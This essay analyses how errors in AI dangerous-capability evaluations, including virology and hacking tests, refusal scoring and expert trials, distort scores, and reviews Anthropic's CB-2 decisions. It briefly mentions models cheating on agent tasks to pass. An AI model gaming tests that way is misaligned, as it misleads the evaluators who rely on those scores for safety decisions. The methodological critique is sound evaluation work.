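A test overstates the capability of models whose true success rate is below the point where its errors cancel out, and understates that of models above it. That point is 89% (0.40/0.45) for the questions and 20% (0.05/0.25) for the agent tasks. On the agent tasks, the token cap lowers it further and cheating raises it. With the 21% false-acceptance rate implied by Kouremetis's audit of hacking tasks, it would be 51%.

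Whether the errors make dangerous capability look larger or smaller depends on the test. Four-option questions probably overstate the capability of most models. Hacking tests with tight budgets probably understate the capability of the strongest current models, as long as testers remove passes that models got by cheating.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

An error that raises scores weakens the claim that a high-scoring model is dangerous. But it strengthens the claim that a low-scoring model lacks the ability, because a model that fails even when the format makes the test easier probably can't do the task. When an error lowers scores, a high score is stronger evidence of dangerous capability, but a low score may result from the error rather than a lack of ability.

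In the invented example, suppose the developer initially thinks there is an even chance that a model can do a particular item. The table shows the probability the developer should assign after seeing the result, using the strong model's token losses for the agent task.

| Result | Four-option question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 92% |
| Fail | 8% | 31% |

On the agent task, a model with the ability still fails 42.5% of the time, and a model without it fails 95% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is therefore 0.425/(0.425 + 0.95), or 31%, which is too high to rule the ability out.

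Repeating the task may not help much. If the answer key doesn't allow for the model's method, the grader will reject it every time, and a cap that is too low for the task will stop every run.

These percentages apply only to the test item. A developer can be nearly certain that a model solved it and still not know whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Does failing a test show safety?

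Many people find it reassuring when a model fails a test but think a pass proves little. This view depends on the tests being much easier than the real task. Making a biological weapon takes everything a written test covers, plus laboratory skill, equipment and materials, so a model that can't pass the test won't manage the full task.

This reasoning works only if the test is easier in every respect that matters, and a narrow answer key or a tight budget makes it harder in one. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench more than doubled once Anthropic had corrected the grading and changed the harness, so treating the first score as proof of inability would have been wrong. Similarly, a lower token cap would have given Claude Mythos Preview zero on a network attack that it could complete.

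A failure is more reassuring when more time or fairer marking would not fix its cause. For instance, if the transcripts show a model repeatedly recommending the wrong chemical, more time is unlikely to help.

Some passes are stronger evidence of dangerous capability than others, so the second half of the common view is also too sweeping. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP and ProtocolQA, two other common question sets. It tests practical know-how that people rarely write down, while many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. ProtocolQA's faulty procedures are less realistic, because a real attacker could look up the correct versions.

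A high score on the select-all-that-apply version of the virology test is also unlikely to be a product of the format. Ho and Berg point out that models found this version harder than both the single-answer and the open-ended versions. They remain sceptical, though, about assuming that any such score translates into help for an amateur.

### The case for much harder tests

If passing a test proves little, developers will respond to each pass by writing a slightly harder test. With this approach, a model might soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify burdensome restrictions. It would be better to agree in advance on a test that would convince them and work backwards from it.

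One such test would be a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each might get $50,000, three months and the use of a basic laboratory. They would have to find a method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. Half would have an AI mentor, and half would have only the internet. The trial by Hong and colleagues came fairly close, but its participants had an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials.

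Ho and Berg note that even this kind of trial may overestimate the help a model gives if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and underestimate it if participants have less time or determination than a real attacker. People would also have to agree on what success rate counts as alarming, since 5% might be enough for some and far too low for others.

Harder tests also make failure less informative. A model that fails to guide a novice through three months of laboratory work might still be very useful to a trained biologist. Developers who want to rule out danger still need easy tests with generous conditions.

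### Does comparison with experts cancel the error?

Testers often compare a model with human experts who took the same test. If the error rates are the same for both, the comparison ranks them correctly, because the formula gives a higher score to whoever succeeds more often. But the measured gap is still the wrong size. With the error rates on the invented questions, a real difference of one percentage point is measured as 0.55 points. All-or-nothing marking can instead widen the gap, as it did with GPT-5.5's lead over virologists.

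The ranking of models and experts can also be wrong if the format helps one side more. An expert who knows 40% of the answers to the invented questions and guesses blindly on the rest would score 53%. The weak model has the knowledge to answer only half as many, but it scores 51% because it makes better use of the cues. Narrow answer keys favour the experts, because other experts wrote them and are likely to expect the same answers. Test conditions can also differ between the two groups. FutureHouse, for example, let its human experts use tools that the models did not have.

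Expert scores may also rest on very few answers, because SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 open questions about rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. That is too few to show whether this expert knows more or less than the model.

Models can also keep improving on a test after they pass the expert baseline. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models, because models had passed that baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% the following year, which suggests that they were right.

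### Do trends survive?

Trends are more reliable than absolute scores, provided that the errors stay the same. If the weak and strong models in the example were two generations from the same developer, both parts of the test would correctly show an improvement. But each part would show a gain of about 38 points, when the real gain was 70 on the questions and 75 on the agent tasks. A developer who used these scores to predict when a model would reach a danger threshold could be wrong by a whole generation.

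The errors often differ between models. A fixed token cap hides more of a stronger model's ability, which makes progress look slower. Newer models may cheat more or less than older ones. Once scores approach the maximum that a faulty answer key allows, further progress hardly shows.

The way refusals are scored can reverse a trend. On World Class Bio, SecureBio reports 53.2% for GPT-5.5, 56.2% for the older GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.4 after correcting for refusals. The two older models refused about 16% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 refused about 5%. If every refusal counted as a failure, the older models would score about 47% and 48%, and GPT-5.5 would be ahead. Leaving refusals out can favour the older models if they refused the harder questions, while counting refusals as failures assumes the models didn't know the answers. The data are not enough to determine which order reflects what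 the models know.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. Two models that fell "below the threshold" may therefore have been judged against different standards.

### What outsiders could tell from the laboratories' tests

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025. They found no published information on whether four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run such tests. Meta said only that its tests of Llama 4 included red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful help out of a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used public question sets, but models had already mastered most of these, and the companies said little about their other tests.

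In a trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set its highest warning level at five times the score of people who had only internet access. That group scored 25%, so the warning level would be 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range or the marking rubric. Outsiders therefore could not tell how close the model came to the warning level, or whether any errors made it look more or less capable.

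Secrecy about weapons explains some of the missing detail, though probably not all of it. Ho and Berg also point to a conflict of interest, because developers who report less capability face fewer restrictions. This is a reason to trust outside testers more.

They concluded that the tests did not strongly support the claim that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. Yet they thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, because its tests could no longer rule out such help. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic required evidence of safety, and weak evidence of danger does not provide it.

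### Adding 22 hours of conversation

When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it addressed the limits of fixed keys by adding expert conversations to its automatic tests. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience with viruses and other microbes, spent a total of about 22 hours talking to two early versions of the model.

Some of the automatic tests had narrow answer keys. In one of ABLE's nine protein-design tasks, the model has to recommend a program that is on a list it can't see. It would get no credit for a suitable program that isn't on the list.

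ABLE's results were also hard to interpret because the model often refused. SecureBio calculated corrected scores by leaving out every run that contained a refusal, even if the model then gave a useful answer. On one task, the model stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. The correction is sensible for comparing models, but it discards evidence that a determined user could get useful answers even when the model states a refusal.

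In conversation, the experts could follow up on answers that no key had anticipated. One gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched an as yet unpublished study. The experts also found a weakness that a one-question test would miss. The model sometimes misread a scientific paper, then defended its false conclusion until someone pointed out the error, which a novice might never have done.

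SecureBio judged that the model's tendency to stay general probably limits its value to novices, but that it could still help experienced people plan. A single score could not have separated those two groups. But three people's impressions are hard to repeat or compare, refusals kept two of the experts from fully exploring their own specialities, and nobody systematically tried to get around the safeguards.

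### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now relies mainly on people's judgement for its most consequential decision about biology. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, defines two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1.

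Anthropic released the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results of an exercise in which people worked with the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

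However, no plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited barely relevant papers and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but a poor judge of what was new or important.

The low feasibility scores are weaker evidence than they look. Sixteen hours is very little time for a well-funded team, and the participants also had problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic does not necessarily blame on the model. Both would lower the scores. The errors of judgement are better evidence, because more time would not obviously fix them. But Anthropic found in testing Mythos 5.1 that users who knew how to challenge the model often caught its errors, and a well-funded team would probably include such people.

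Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, since the improvement over earlier models was modest and unlikely to have pushed this one past the threshold, but he has doubts about the method. Anthropic has not said what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, so each new model can score slightly higher without triggering a response. The models' ability could then jump if someone finds a way around their usual failings, and he is not convinced that these exercises would reveal this in advance.

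Another weakness is the small number of experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the previous decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that no outside body checked it. Of the three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four. Expert judgement avoids the errors of a fixed key, but with three judges, one person's opinion can change the result.

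A wrong decision about CB-2 would matter less than it seems, because Anthropic no longer waits for a model to cross the threshold before restricting access. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* described the decision on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. The company restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities anyway, and did the same with Mythos 5.1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice official by adding warning levels below CB-2, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has reduced.
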